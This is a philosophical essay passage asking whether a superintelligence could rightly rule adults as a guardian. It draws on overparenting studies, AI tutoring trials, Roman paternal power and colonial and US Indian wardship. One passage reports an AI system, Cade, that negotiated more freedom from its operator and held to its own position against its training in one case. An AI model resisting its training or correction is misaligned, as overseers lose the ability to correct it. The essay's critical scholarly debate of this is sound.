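The girl has a child's pleasures and a child's mind, and other people decide for her. These three things can occur separately. Most adults under a superintelligence would have adult minds, so at least at first they would avoid two of Hannan's four bad features of childhood, poor reasoning and an unsettled identity. They would still be dominated and vulnerable because of the guardian's power.

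Domination is also harder to excuse when the people dominated are adults. A small child needs someone to impose a bedtime so that she gets enough sleep. Tomlin observes that, as an adult, he can get the same benefit by choosing to go to bed, and that this is surely better. A superintelligence would have some argument for compelling adults if it could not benefit them otherwise, but not if it could simply offer them the benefit.

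Gheaus describes a city where a weekend of heavy snow has stopped the buses and shut the schools. In one version, children play outside while adults struggle to work. In another, the government declares a holiday, everyone takes a turn at clearing the roads, and the adults join in the snowball fights. These adults have time off and have decided that some lost output doesn't matter much, but nobody has put them under a guardian.

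Machines could clear the roads and make such holidays far more common. Brighouse and Swift think being carefree is a flaw in most adults, but Gheaus sees nothing wrong with it unless it leads to irresponsible behaviour. With fewer urgent duties, adults could probably be carefree more often without letting anyone down.

Some of the goods of childhood do seem to need a protector. Andrew Franklin-Hall, whom Gheaus quotes, says children don't have to make certain decisions with lasting consequences. Adults can have some of this freedom too. Bankruptcy law lets people start again after a failed business without stopping them from opening another. Adults can also hand a decision to somebody they trust and take it back later, which a child usually can't do.

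A defender of guardianship might answer that adults have forgotten how to play, and that a superintelligence should take charge for a while to teach them. But Hannan said in a talk about having children, *Why Parental Interests Cannot Justify Unlimited Procreation* (2015), that we don't normally think it permissible to put people in a bad state, even temporarily, so that we can help them out of it. Newborns are at least already helpless when their parents start caring for them, but these adults wouldn't be helpless before the superintelligence took charge.

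## What research on overprotective parents and AI help shows

The adults in Gheaus's snowbound city know how to clear their own roads. If a superintelligence had cleared the roads for fifty years, perhaps none of them would know how, and the same could be true of running a business or nursing the sick. Nobody can yet study people in that position, but psychologists have studied parents who keep managing children old enough to manage themselves, and education researchers have tested whether students learn less when AI helps them.

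### How researchers measure overparenting

Psychologists call overprotective parenting "overparenting", or "helicopter parenting" because the parents hover. Zhang and Ji (2024), in *Overparenting and offspring depression, anxiety, and internalizing symptoms*, quote a definition of it as too much involvement in a child's life and decisions for the child's stage of development. The same act can therefore be ordinary care at one age and overparenting at another. A mother who rings the school about her seven-year-old's lost coat is looking after him, but if she rings his employer about a lost coat when he is twenty-five, she is overparenting.

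Researchers usually measure overprotective parenting by asking the children. In *Helicopter Parenting and Youth Affective Well-Being*, Wang, Boele and colleagues (2025) asked students in Hong Kong how often in the past week their mother had "tried to solve a problem for you before you even experienced it". They also asked how often she had followed their day through social media, paid strong attention to their assignments or exams, or made suggestions to help them get things done. Students answered on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very often).

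Good parents and good friends also make suggestions, so a high score doesn't prove that anyone is overprotected. A superintelligence might score close to the maximum just by giving advice and seeing problems coming.

The usual explanation of why overparenting might do harm comes from self-determination theory, which the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci developed. They hold that everyone has three basic psychological needs: autonomy (the experience of acting by one's own choice), competence (the feeling that one can do things well) and relatedness (closeness to other people). A mother who picks her son's university courses may make the degree feel less like his own. She also implies that he would have chosen badly, and he may feel less close to her because she doesn't trust him. On this theory, he could be unhappier even if she picked the right courses.

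### How large the effects are

The largest recent analysis, *Intrusive Parenting and Adolescent Internalizing and Externalizing Symptoms* (Ryan, Zimmer-Gembeck and colleagues, 2026), combined 231 studies of people aged 13 to 25. Intrusive parenting had a correlation of 0.24 with anxiety, depression and similar symptoms, based on data from 152,280 people, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. Its correlation with aggression, rule-breaking and similar behavior was 0.22.

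Intrusive parenting includes hovering and psychological control, such as making a child feel guilty or withholding affection until she gives in. Psychological control had a stronger link with anxiety and depression than helicopter parenting did. Two analyses of overparenting alone gave lower figures. *Associations Between Overparenting and Offspring's Mental Health* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined 44 studies with 21,607 people and found correlations of 0.16 with anxiety and 0.20 with depression. Zhang and Ji reviewed 52 articles and found correlations of 0.14 and 0.15, respectively.

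These effects are too small to show from a student's parents whether the student is depressed. If researchers split a large group of students in half by how much their parents hover, and scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.20, about 56% of the students with more hovering parents would have more depressive symptoms than the typical student, compared with about 44% of the other half.

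The effects on how young adults cope are about the same size. In *Parenting in Overdrive*, McCoy, Dimler and Rodrigues (2024) combined 53 studies and found that young adults with helicopter parents adjusted less well to their studies, were worse at regulating themselves and had less self-efficacy, the belief that one can succeed at things. They describe the effects as small to moderate. Across fourteen studies with 6,286 people in total, the effect on self-efficacy was about −0.20. If that effect is real, it could reinforce itself, since people who doubt their abilities have a reason to keep asking for help. But a student who doubts that she could run a household may still run one well when she has to.

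The averages also combine studies whose results differed far more than chance would explain, and neither the kind of parenting nor the kind of family accounted for much of the variation. Hu and colleagues found that young people with more overprotective parents were slightly more satisfied with their lives (0.09), mainly because of the non-Western samples, where the figure was 0.15. They suggest that in cultures that value family closeness, children may see such involvement as love. Ryan and colleagues found that the link between overprotective parenting and symptoms did not differ significantly between regions of the world. Both results could be right, because a daughter can be grateful for her mother's attention and also be anxious.

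If control does harm because the child has outgrown it, older children should suffer more from it. Hu and colleagues found this for anxiety, where the correlation was 0.11 among adolescents and about 0.18 among adults. But Ryan and colleagues found that the link with aggression and rule-breaking was weaker from age nineteen. Most of the adults in this research are students of about twenty, and almost none are like Ines, who is forty.

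### Whether the parents cause the harm

Of the 74 studies in the review *Overparenting and Emerging Adult Development*, 70 measured everything at a single time, so they can't show whether the overparenting or the child's difficulties came first. A mother may make her son's phone calls because he is already terrified of the telephone. Self-reports can also be inaccurate, because a depressed student may remember her parents as more intrusive than they were. Ryan and colleagues did find larger effects when only the children reported than when several people did.

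Genes could produce a correlation too. An anxious father may hover over his daughter and also pass on a tendency to anxiety, so she might have been just as anxious if he had hovered less. A child's own genes may also affect how her parents treat her. *Parental differential treatment and symptoms of child psychopathology*, a twin study, tested this possibility.

Some research designs rule out part of this. *Positive and Negative Parenting Practices and Offspring Disruptive Behavior* combines such studies, covering 35,201 people, and finds a correlation of 0.13 between negative parenting and children's disruptive behaviour, but no reliable link for positive parenting. These studies look at a different kind of bad parenting from overprotection, and a different kind of trouble in children, but they make it more plausible that parents have a modest effect.

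*Examining bidirectional associations between overprotective parenting and adolescent problem behaviors* (2026) surveyed 588 Flemish adolescents, their parents and their teachers twice, two years apart. Earlier studies had disagreed, possibly because they made different choices, such as whom to ask, so the researchers repeated the analysis under many combinations of these choices. Problem behaviors increased more, on average, among adolescents with more overprotective parents. The evidence that problem behaviors led to more protection was weaker.

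Wang and colleagues looked at shorter periods. They surveyed 350 first-year students every two weeks, sixteen times. This let them test whether a student felt worse after her mother had hovered more than usual, instead of comparing her with other students. Genes and family income can't explain such a link, because they stay much the same from one fortnight to the next.

After their mothers hovered more than usual, students reported feeling less autonomous and less close to others, but no less competent. Lower autonomy and closeness came before worse moods. These results fit most of self-determination theory's explanation. But the total effect of hovering on mood was not statistically significant, so students' moods may hardly have changed. All the students were living at home because of the pandemic, which may have made a mother's attention harder to escape or more welcome.

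Other studies suggest different mechanisms. PsyPost's *Helicopter parenting and competence frustration* describes a survey of 211 first-semester American students in which feelings of incompetence linked controlling parents to poorer adjustment. *The longitudinal relationship between helicopter parenting and depressive symptoms among university students* followed 491 students over three surveys and found that less exercise accounted for part of the link between the two. Overparenting probably harms some young people, but researchers are less sure how than popular accounts of helicopter parents imply.

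### Parents who support autonomy

Parents can stop hovering without leaving a child alone. Psychologists who use self-determination theory recommend supporting a child's autonomy by listening to their point of view, explaining the reasons for rules and offering real choices. Across 36 studies, this kind of parenting had a correlation of 0.38 with good psychological health, clearly larger than the figures for overparenting, though the same doubts about cause apply. In *Disentangling Autonomy-Supportive and Psychologically Controlling Parenting*, Bradshaw, Duineveld and colleagues (2024) treat autonomy support and psychological control as separate processes, and a distracted parent might do little of either.

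This research measures autonomy as a feeling. Wang and colleagues asked students whether they agreed with the statement "I feel a sense of choice and freedom in the things I undertake." The man on the lake could explain the currents to his ward, let her choose the hour and the route, take her complaints seriously and row a little further off. She might then feel free even though he still forbade her to swim alone. Autonomy in the philosophers' sense includes the authority to decide. The questionnaire doesn't cover that authority, so guardians can learn from this research how to treat a ward but not when to release one.

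Some of what drives overprotective parents might not affect a machine. *Autonomy and overparenting* (2024) concluded that parents may overparent because of their own desires and needs, with little regard for what the child is like. The University of Arizona's *Perfectionists May be More Prone to Helicopter Parenting, Study Finds* reports two studies, one of 302 parents and one of 290 pairs of parents and young adults, that both linked overparenting to perfectionism. Some parents evidently treat a child's success as a measure of their own. A superintelligence need not judge itself this way. But if its makers were sued over each accident to a person in its care, they might worry about themselves, and they could train it to be as cautious as an anxious parent.

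### Experiments on AI help

Unlike overprotective mothering, AI help can be randomly assigned in an experiment. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports one such experiment, held at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Nearly a thousand students in about fifty classrooms took part in four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

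One group practised with only their textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, which worked much like the ChatGPT of the time. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same underlying model but, according to Knowledge at Wharton, drew on teachers' input and gave students hints instead of answers. Everyone then took a test without AI.

KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students with GPT Base solved 48 per cent more practice problems correctly than students with only textbooks, but scored 17 per cent lower on the test. Bastani and colleagues think these students used GPT Base as a "crutch". Students with GPT Tutor solved 127 per cent more practice problems than the textbook group and did about as well on the test, so the better design prevented the harm but produced no measurable gain in learning.

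GPT-4, the model behind both tools, is now far out of date, and one experiment in one school can't settle much. A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments, would normally help, but *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 meta-analyses of AI in education. All 39 favoured AI, and the auditors found serious flaws in them that peer reviewers had missed.

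In a more careful Stanford University review from November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues started with 1,686 papers and found only 52 with strong evidence about cause and effect. They concluded that AI is more likely to help students learn when they use it to understand something than when they have it produce work for them, though neither use helps consistently. In *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, Schwartz (2026) reported for Education Week that almost all the promising uses came with caveats.

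Rismanchian and colleagues found evidence that people lose ability when they outsource work. They analysed a US online maths platform where some practice problems were plain text, which students could paste into a chatbot, and others used graphs, which were harder to paste. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time on the text problems than on the graph problems. In supervised tests, where cheating was difficult, they also did worse on text problems relative to graph problems, apparently because they had skipped the work that would have taught them.

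Other trials found that AI improved people's abilities. Contractor and Reyes had 211 American undergraduates learn an unfamiliar technical subject and write an essay about it, using either AI or traditional resources. The AI group knew more immediately afterwards and a week later. Students who mainly used AI to draft their essays wrote better essays while they had access to it, but lost that advantage when they later wrote alone. Students chose how to use the AI, so those who asked it for explanations may have been more eager to learn in the first place.

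Students do not always learn more from a helper that holds back, as GPT Tutor did. In a trial by Cao and colleagues with 199 American college students, those who got the answer and an explanation at once scored higher on a later test than those whose chatbot offered encouragement and hints first. The students who got hints felt more independent, however. A guardian that judged its success by how independent its wards felt could likewise choose less effective help for adults. Walker and colleagues report several other trials in which students enjoyed working with AI more but learned no more.

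A machine can also build people's ability while making more of their decisions. In a five-month programming course in Taiwan, Chung and colleagues gave 770 high school students the same AI tutor. Software chose the next exercises for some students based on how they had been working, while the rest followed a fixed order from easy to hard. The students with personalised exercises did better on an exam without AI, by 0.15 standard deviations, which would lift an average student past about 6 in every 100 classmates. They had less control over what they practised but became more capable, as often happens with good teaching. This is the most encouraging result in this research for anyone who hopes that a superintelligence could bring people up well.

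### From students to a superintelligence's wards

All these trials were short compared with a guardianship. Some courses lasted months, but the review found no evidence on whether gains last long-term, and the American trials that retested students did so after about a week. Nobody has measured what happens to a person who relies on AI for every important decision for thirty years, let alone whether she would lose the capacity to care about things, as Rousse fears. A superintelligence would also be a far better teacher than GPT-4 was. The students' results show one way help can go wrong, but not how quickly adults would decline.

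Researchers in these trials took the AI away before testing participants. A defender of permanent guardianship could object that such tests are pointless if the guardian never leaves. Most people today can't shoe a horse, and this doesn't bother them because they don't need to.

This is a fair reply about many skills, but some skills let people judge the guardian or do without it. If adults can't follow an argument about medicine or money without help, they can't tell whether the superintelligence's decisions are good, and they would find it very hard to replace the superintelligence. Years of help could also push Ines below the competence threshold she must meet to be free to open her guesthouse. The superintelligence would then gain authority over her savings because it had looked after them.

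Parenting research could understate or overstate the harm from an overprotective superintelligence. Students with hovering parents also have friends, teachers and employers who expect them to cope, and they will probably leave home. A superintelligence might manage their social life, school and work as well as their home, so the harm could be much larger than a correlation of 0.20 suggests. The harm could also be smaller, because a superintelligence might never make anyone feel guilty or withhold affection, and that kind of psychological control is more strongly linked to anxiety and depression than hovering is.

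The harm would also be harder to detect. Psychologists learned about overparenting by comparing families, and Bastani and colleagues needed a comparison group of students with only textbooks. If one superintelligence looked after everyone, there would be no one left to compare with. People would have to keep some groups or areas of life outside its care, or at least measure people's abilities before it took charge.

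But suppose a superintelligence learned from all this research. It taught people well, explained its rules, offered them choices and let them do whatever they could for themselves, and the adults in its care were capable and no more anxious than before. It could still close the winter pass to Ines. The studies wouldn't show that this was wrong, because they measure how well people do, and her complaint is that the decision was hers to make. She could make the same complaint about her father if he tried to stop her when she was forty, even if psychologists had found that overprotective parents do no harm.

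## Parents who age and die, and guardians who do not

Ines could at least expect to outlive a father who still tried to run her life when she was forty, but not a superintelligence that did the same. Parents also grow weaker as their children grow stronger, and the children later become adults who raise children themselves. Parental authority may be acceptable partly because of this pattern, which a guardian that never aged or died would break.

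### Everyone is young once

Rules that treat people differently by age seem less unfair than rules that treat them differently by race or sex, because nearly everyone passes through the same ages. Many philosophers explain this by saying that equality concerns whole lives. Suppose Ines and her father each spend eighteen years under a guardian and sixty-two years in charge of themselves. He could overrule her when she was ten, but they are equal over their whole lives.

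Under a permanent guardian, every human would be a ward for life, and the superintelligence would never be one. Aristotle thought young people accept being governed because they will govern in their turn, but these wards would never get a turn. A defender might answer that fairness applies only between people, so it doesn't apply to a machine with no interests of its own. On this view, no human could complain that others had it better, because all humans would be wards.

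People born later could complain, however. The political philosopher Juliana Bidadanure argues in *Justice Across Ages* (2021) that successive generations should be roughly equal over their whole lives. A woman born in 1950 might run her own life for sixty years before a superintelligence took over, while her great-granddaughter would never run hers. The defender could say that the great-granddaughter gets an extra century of good health in exchange, but that would answer her complaint only if welfare were all that mattered.

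Taking turns doesn't make every arrangement fair, though. The philosopher Dennis McKerlie imagined a city where the old live in miserable retirement homes and the young live in the lovely residences that the old once occupied. Everyone gets the same life overall, but the city still seems dreadful. In *Moral Equality and Age Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2023) accepts that such a situation seems unjust, though less so than discrimination by race or gender. Bidadanure concludes that young and old must also stand as equals at any moment, without one group dominating or stigmatising the other. By that standard, a superintelligence that ruled everyone until the age of fifty would wrong the forty-year-olds, even though it would treat all humans alike over their lifetimes.

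A child's present needs justify her parents' authority better than the promise that she will one day have her own turn at it. Those needs also justify authority over a terminally ill child, who will never get that turn.

The turn that children wait for is control over their own lives. Adults who never have children never hold a parent's authority over anyone, but they have no complaint, because they gained that control at eighteen. A superintelligence could therefore remain the guardian of all children forever without this kind of unfairness, as long as it released each of them on time.

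### Grown men in their fathers' power

In ancient Rome, a father's legal power over his children lasted until he died. Gaius remarked in his second-century AD law textbook, *Gai Institutiones* (Poste's edition, 1904), that hardly any other people gave fathers such power. The oldest living man in the male line held this power. The historian Richard Saller explains in a radio interview (Entitled Opinions, *Richard Saller on the Ancient Rome*) that a thirty-year-old with a son of his own was not yet the legal head of a family if his father was still alive.

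A grown Roman son under his father's power could sit in the Senate, but for most of the Republic he could own nothing. According to *Paternal Power as to Property of Child* (2020), the law allowed him only the use of a fund called a *peculium*, on the same terms as a slave. According to notes in Arjava (1998), *Paternal Power in Late Antiquity*, even a son with free management of his fund normally couldn't give any of it away. He needed his father's order to free a slave who was part of it, and he couldn't take his father to court over it.

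A Roman father's legal power over his son did not depend on whether the son could manage his own affairs. Guardianship was a separate institution for people who couldn't yet do so. A boy whose father had died had a guardian only until puberty, which the law put at fourteen, though by the third century it treated twenty-five as the real start of adulthood. Even a fatherless two-year-old was legally the head of his own family. A senator of forty whose father was alive therefore had weaker property rights than many orphans.

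A father could release his son early by pretending to sell him to another man, who then freed him. The first two times, this returned the son to his father's power, but the third sale ended that power for good. Gaius lists other exits, such as becoming a priest of Jupiter or joining a colony on the father's orders, but none that a son could demand. He says explicitly that a daughter could not compel her father to release her. He later explains that children who left their father's power lost their right under the old statute to inherit from him. A superintelligence that owned most of the economy could let anyone leave on similar terms, but few people could afford to.

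Over the centuries, Roman law gave grown sons more property rights. Under the early emperors, soldiers could own whatever they gained through their service, and later high officials could too. Eventually sons also owned what they inherited from their mothers, though their fathers kept the use of it. Macmillan's *The Roman Family*, a textbook, reports that in practice adult children also controlled money unofficially, and that fathers rarely used their power of life and death except to abandon newborns. Sparrow would still call these fathers masters, and would say the same of a superintelligence that was equally lenient.

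If a brother and sister shared a guardian after their father's death, the boy left guardianship at puberty, but the girl stayed in it even when she was grown up and married. Gaius reports that the old lawyers justified this by women's "levity of disposition". Bearing children could release a woman, and by the time Gaius wrote, the guardianship of women had become a formality. But in principle it was a lifelong guardianship over one kind of person, and whole-life equality could never have excused it, because the sister would never have her brother's position. Humans under a permanent guardian would be in the same position as the sister.

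### If Roman fathers had never died

Most Romans didn't spend long as adults in their fathers' power, because their fathers died. Saller puts life expectancy at birth between 25 and 30 years, and Roman men married at about thirty, so they knew they might not live to see their children grown. To estimate how many adults still had fathers, Saller used a computer simulation that ran the births, marriages and deaths of a model population month by month (*The demographic background*, 2009). In the simulation, about half of Romans had lost their fathers by twenty, and only 19 per cent of men still had a living father at thirty.

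The death rates come from a modern model life table, not from Roman records. But Saller says in *Patria potestas and the stereotype of the Roman family* (1986) that the number of generations alive together depends most on age at marriage, for which the evidence is relatively good.

John Chrysostom, a preacher of the late fourth century, remarked that sons grew annoyed when their fathers lived too long. A decree from the 70s AD stopped lenders from suing over most loans to sons in their fathers' power. Its preamble mentioned a man named Macedo, who was deep in debt and murdered his father to inherit sooner. Some French historians have argued that the law made parricide almost a national obsession. Saller's figures make that harder to believe, since four men in five had lost their fathers by the age of thirty.

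Under the rules Gaius sets out, a Roman grandfather's death freed his grandchildren unless they then passed into their own father's power. If fathers had never died, nobody would have been freed this way. If a man had two sons, each of them had two sons, and so on for ten generations, he would have 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 male descendants in his power. He would own everything they earned, apart from soldiers' pay and the like. Filmer gave Adam much the same position.

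This imaginary Rome has the same law as the real one, but the law was bearable in the real Rome partly because malaria and other diseases limited how long fathers held power, while the law itself set no such limit. Romans might have reformed the law sooner if they had needed to, but the fathers, who had the most to lose from reform, would have owned nearly all the property.

### When the daughter knows better

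Ageing reverses the difference in competence between parent and child long before either dies. When Ines is fifty, her father is seventy-eight and wants to cross the winter pass once more, alone. She now understands snow far better than he does. She may argue with him, lend him her beacon or offer to go along, but she may not lock him in the house. She would have that authority if greater competence were enough to confer it. If he developed dementia, a court might make her his guardian, but it would do so because he could no longer manage well enough, and it could choose somebody else.

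Philosophers disagree about what Ines does owe her father. Jane English, in *What Do Grown Children Owe Their Parents?* (first published in 1979), rejects the word "owe" because a loving relationship doesn't involve debts. On this view, Ines has reason to help her father if they are close, as friends have reason to help each other, but her help isn't repayment. Claudia Mills sets out the usual case against repayment in *Duties to Aging Parents*. Parents have a duty to bring up their children, and nobody owes repayment to people for doing their duty. Small children also didn't choose the benefits they received.

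English's account seems too lenient on a daughter who has simply stopped being friendly. Simon Keller asks readers to imagine a rich son who can't be bothered to help his poor, lonely and perfectly loving parents, and to try not to disapprove of him. Keller thinks that theories of debt, gratitude and friendship all model filial duty on some other relationship. He starts instead from the special goods that parents and children can give each other and could hardly get from anyone else. A daughter's Sunday phone call to her elderly father is one of these goods, but mending his boiler is not, because a plumber could do it.

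None of these theories gives Ines the right to govern her father. A debtor has no power over his creditor, and friends don't run each other's lives. On Keller's account, ordering her father about would probably spoil the goods she is supposed to provide. Many people in ordinary families are therefore more capable than a relative they love and look after, but have no authority over that relative. Anyone who argues that a superintelligence may rule humans because it is wiser and cares about them has to explain why the same argument fails for Ines.

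### Humans as the ageing parents of AI

This makes the rival comparison, with AI as the child, more attractive than it looks at first. A superintelligence that was humanity's grown-up child could be far more capable than humans and devoted to them without being in charge of them. Nicolas Berggruen, writing in Noema, wants people to teach AI filial piety, the Confucian reverence for parents. Confucius said that feeding one's parents isn't enough, since people also feed their dogs and horses, which is a useful reply to anyone who would be satisfied with being a superintelligence's well-kept pet.

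Reverence may not protect much, however. A son can honour his father at every meal and still make all the decisions about the farm. Theories of filial duty don't offer much protection either. A superintelligence never asked to exist, and its makers built it for their own purposes, so it would hardly owe them repayment. Keller's special goods are those that only one's own child can give, so they don't include food and medicine, which any machine could supply. Ines leaves her father free to cross the pass because he is a competent adult, and a stranger should do so for the same reason. The comparison with ageing parents is a vivid reminder of a rule that applies to all competent adults, whether or not they are parents.

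The most developed plan for raising AI in this way is "autonomy-supporting parenting", which Till Mossakowski and Helena Grass recommended in July 2026 in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*. Developers would start with strong guidance and gradually loosen control, handing over decisions in limited areas first. They would maintain the relationship through negotiation and aim for the AI to hold its values as its own rather than merely obey. In practice, a company would negotiate an AI's guiding principles with it and discuss a planned shutdown instead of announcing one.

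Mossakowski and Grass admit that this carries considerable risks, but argue that the alternative is worse, because control would have to succeed for ever and a single failure could be catastrophic. If developers loosen control in steps, the early mistakes happen while the AI is still weak enough for people to recover. This is a good reason to start early, but it helps less with the last step, when the AI is too strong for people to take back what they have handed over, as a parent can take back the car keys from a teenager.

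Their evidence so far is one system, called Cade, built on Anthropic's model Claude, which emailed them after they published an early version of the paper. At first, Cade's operator approved everything it did in the outside world. Over about three months, the two negotiated more freedom for Cade, until it was writing to people on its own. Cade also logged seven cases in which its training to comply conflicted with a position it had recorded as its own, and it held to its position in one of them.

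Mossakowski and Grass call this a first proof of concept, though they aren't sure that Cade has developed values of its own. They also suggest the log as a possible first measure of an AI's strength of character. Someone worried about control would see a high score as a warning, since a system that resists its training more often is also harder to correct.

Mossakowski and Grass hope that once the AI has grown up, humans will keep its cooperation by surprising it with creativity, emotion and other distinctively human abilities, so that it goes on granting people their rights. Their comparison with a family fails here. Ines's father doesn't have to be interesting to keep his right to make his own decisions, and he can still choose to cross the pass even if he tells the same three stories every Sunday.

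He also has protections that humanity might lack. The law would stop Ines from locking him in. She also has a selfish reason to want a society in which capable children leave their parents free, because she will be old one day and her own children are watching how she behaves. A machine that never weakened would not have that reason, though it might have a similar one if it expected a more capable successor and wanted that successor to treat it well.

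### Whether death matters to the justification

Someone could reply that parents' mortality plays no part in justifying their authority. If a drug stopped people ageing, mothers would still have authority over six-year-olds, and it would still end when the children grew up. An immortal mother who released her daughter at eighteen would do nothing wrong, and the man on the lake does wrong now even though he is mortal. On this view, a Roman father's power over a forty-year-old senator was wrong because it continued after the son could manage his own affairs, and the father's approaching death didn't make it right.

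This seems correct about the justification, but death also limits the damage when a guardian wrongly refuses to end the guardianship. If a guardian has a 3 per cent chance of dying each year, a guardianship that only death can end will last about 1/0.03, or 33 years, on average, and if the chance is zero, it will last for ever. The ward on the lake will probably swim alone eventually, whatever her guardian thinks. If the guardian were a superintelligence, every mistake about whether people were ready would last until somebody corrected it.

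The prospect of death also affects what a loving guardian wants. Saller's Roman fathers kept their wills up to date because they knew they might die while their children were young. Similarly, a mother who can't bear to let go of her daughter still has to teach her to cope, because one day the girl will have to live without her. A guardian that will always be there can love its wards just as much without ever having to consider how they would live without it. It would prepare them for independence only if it valued their independence for its own sake. Many parents do, and still would if they took the drug, but others would probably keep putting off that preparation.

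## How real guardians have treated wards meant to become independent

Governments and courts don't age and die as parents do, and they have often held power over adults while promising to prepare them to manage alone. Their records are the closest thing to evidence of how guardians behave when their wards can't outlive them.

### Colonial rule

In *On Liberty*, Mill described some whole peoples as being in their "nonage", the word Filmer had used for minority. He held that a despot could rightly rule them if he aimed at their improvement and actually brought it about. This exception to liberty suited the East India Company, which governed much of India and employed Mill for thirty-five years. Requiring actual improvement is stricter than requiring good intentions, but Mill named nobody to check whether a ruler had achieved it, and in India the rulers judged for themselves. No examiner ever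 declared Indians ready to govern themselves, and Britain left in 1947 after decades of mass campaigns against its rule and a war that had exhausted its finances.

After the First World War, the victors shared out Germany's colonies and the Ottoman Empire's Arab lands. Article 22 of the League of Nations Covenant described the inhabitants as "not yet able to stand by themselves" and called their well-being and development "a sacred trust of civilization". "Advanced nations" would hold these territories under mandates and exercise "tutelage" over their people. The mandates for most of the Arab lands would last until the people could stand alone, but the article set no date or test for this. It didn't mention independence for the African and Pacific territories.

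A commission in Geneva read the governing powers' annual reports. It couldn't inspect the territories, and inhabitants had to send their petitions through the government they were complaining about. Iraq was the only mandate to become independent before the Second World War. Britain proposed its release in 1932, although members of the commission doubted its readiness. By then Britain had little to lose, because a treaty let it keep air bases there. South Africa, which had more to lose in South West Africa, now Namibia, kept control until 1990 despite years of guerrilla war and international pressure.

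The United Nations replaced most of the remaining mandates with trusteeships, whose stated aim was self-government or independence. Its Trusteeship Council could hear petitioners directly and send missions to the territories. In 1954 one mission thought that Tanganyika, now mainland Tanzania, could govern itself within twenty to twenty-five years. Britain, which ran the territory, objected to any timetable. Tanganyika became independent in 1961, after its people organised a nationalist movement that won nearly every seat it contested.

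In 1950 the UN General Assembly placed Somalia under the trusteeship of Italy, its former colonial ruler, for ten years. Somalia became independent a few months early. All eleven trusteeships have now ended. The last was Palau's, in 1994. Palau was part of a group of Pacific islands that the United States had held for their military value and used for nuclear tests.

By 1960 many former colonies had joined the General Assembly, and they changed the rule on when colonies should become independent. The United Nations' *Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples* (1960) states that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". Eighty-nine countries voted for it, none voted against, and nine abstained, including Britain, France, Belgium, Portugal and the United States.

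The declaration doesn't imply that preparation is unimportant. The Congo had become independent from Belgium that June with only a handful of university graduates, and its army mutinied within a week. Belgium had ruled the Congo for half a century and had barely let Congolese people into universities before the 1950s, which weakens the argument a defender of guardianship could make that Belgium left too soon. If a guardian can use its wards' unreadiness as a reason to stay, it has an incentive not to teach them. The declaration removes that incentive, though it also means that some releases will go badly.

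### Wards of the United States

In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), the Cherokee asked the Supreme Court to stop Georgia from imposing its laws on their territory. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that their relation to the United States resembled "that of a ward to his guardian". He concluded that they were not a foreign state and that the Court therefore couldn't hear their case. By 1839 the US Army had driven most of them west, and thousands had died.

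The government later promised to end wardship. Under the Dawes Act of 1887, it divided reservations into individual plots and held each in trust, untaxed, for twenty-five years, while its owner learned to support himself. He would then receive a "fee patent", a deed of full ownership, and stop being a ward. The Burke Act of 1906 let the secretary of the interior issue the deed early to anyone he considered competent. In *I Didn’t Know That a Patent Was a Dangerous Thing*, McMillen (2025) counts more than 32,000 fee patents between 1906 and 1920, covering 4.2 million acres. Officials issued about 10,000 of them without the owners' consent.

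Franklin Lane, who became secretary of the interior in 1913, sent commissions to the reservations to decide who was competent. According to *Competency Commissions and Indian Land Policy, 1913-1920* (McDonnell, 1981), the commissioners questioned people, visited homes and looked mainly for literacy and self-sufficiency. One commissioner, John Wise, spent fifteen to thirty minutes on an ordinary case and required no education. He didn't know what happened to people afterwards, because the Indian Office kept no record. Another, O. M. McPherson, thought the Kiowa were not ready, and mentioned the men's long hair and ear ornaments as well as how few adults spoke English.

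Lane also designed a ceremony in which the new owner stepped out of a tepee, shot an arrow to show that he was leaving his old life behind, put his hands on a plough and received a purse to remind him to save. Before the first ceremony, in 1916, Lane learned that many of the participants had already agreed to sell their land, and he withdrew twenty-five names.

By the end of 1917, according to McMillen, the commissions had issued only 1,824 patents, while the government's local superintendents had issued 13,545. That year the commissioner of Indian affairs, Cato Sells, largely stopped testing people and decided that anyone with half Indian ancestry or less would get a patent, whether or not they wanted it.

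Officials disagreed about what a request for release showed. The agent at Crow Creek in South Dakota thought that asking for a patent was evidence of incompetence, since an owner could use his land just as well in trust and pay no tax. The superintendent at Coeur d'Alene in Idaho took refusing a patent as a sign of competence and recommended patents for people who didn't want them. An owner could therefore lose the protection of the trust because he understood the danger of giving it up.

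A land patent ended the government's supervision, but it also put the land at risk by ending the tax exemption and the ban on selling. In 1908 the Indian Office found that 60 per cent of the people it had released had already lost their land. The Omaha in Nebraska lost 95 per cent of their land after a commission visited them. Tsomah, a Kiowa woman, said in 1928 that she "didn't want to be turned loose by the Government". She had no money for the taxes, so she had to sell. Others mortgaged their land to pay the tax and lost it when they couldn't repay the loan.

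Some people resisted release for reasons other than wanting to be governed. The Nez Perce leaders called trust protection a property right that their people had given up land and independence to get. McDonnell reports that on the Umatilla reservation in Oregon, a commission found an interpreter named Leo Sampson competent. He told Lane that white neighbours would try to take his land, and that others on the reservation had seen his trouble and decided it was better to stay classed as incompetent. Lane routinely sent the patent by registered mail to people who might refuse it.

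People usually suspect a guardian of gaining by delay, and in 1920 a congressional committee warned Wise of the charge that the Indian Office was keeping competent people as wards to stay in business. But others gained much more from haste. Settlers wanted the land, counties wanted the taxes, and Lane wanted to be rid of the responsibility. At the Otoe agency in Oklahoma, the superintendent and his clerk worked with a land dealer to get two dozen people to apply, vouched for their competence and charged them for the service.

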